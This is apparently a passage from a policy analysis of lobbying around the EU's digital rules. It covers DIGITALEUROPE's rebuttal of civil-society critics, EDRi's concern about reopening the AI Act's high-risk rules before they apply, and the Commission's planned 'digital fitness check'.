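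In a reply of 23 February, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objected to the groups calling it a representative of "Big Tech". It has 43 national associations and 120 companies as members, each with one vote, and says large technology firms are only a small part of them. It also says it follows the EU's transparency rules and that its data-protection proposals would not remove core safeguards. Its point about membership is fair, and its campaign for machinery and medical devices supports that point. But equal votes don't show who drafts the positions, and DIGITALEUROPE did not deny making the requests the groups quoted. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a web page that collects companies' replies.

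### Reopening laws before they apply

EDRi and its partners see the precedent as the most serious problem. In their June paper, they argue that if the EU reopens safeguards before they apply whenever powerful interests complain, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". Companies that lose a vote on a new rule could then call it a burden, ask for a delay and use the extra time to seek exemptions. They add that any political majority could use the same shortcut, and they object to its use even for the ban on sexual imagery.

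A vendor of hiring software has an incentive to wait and hope for another postponement rather than pay to prepare for December 2027. If many vendors wait, few will be ready, and industry can present this as a reason to postpone the rules again.

Events after the May deal partly support the argument. German pressure had won relief for machinery, and other industries immediately asked for the same. But companies did not get everything they wanted, and the late standards were a real problem. A ban on changing laws before they apply would have forced the EU to start the high-risk rules without the support it had promised. The EU could more easily address the groups' concern by limiting such early changes to a law's dates and requiring an impact assessment for anything more.

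Beyond the Data Omnibus, the groups expect the same pattern in the "digital fitness check", the Commission's review of how its digital laws work together. Amnesty fears that the review could lead to weaker rules for online platforms under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Unlike the high-risk rules, these laws and the GDPR already apply, so the Commission can study their actual effects before it proposes changes and would find it harder to argue that there is nothing to assess.
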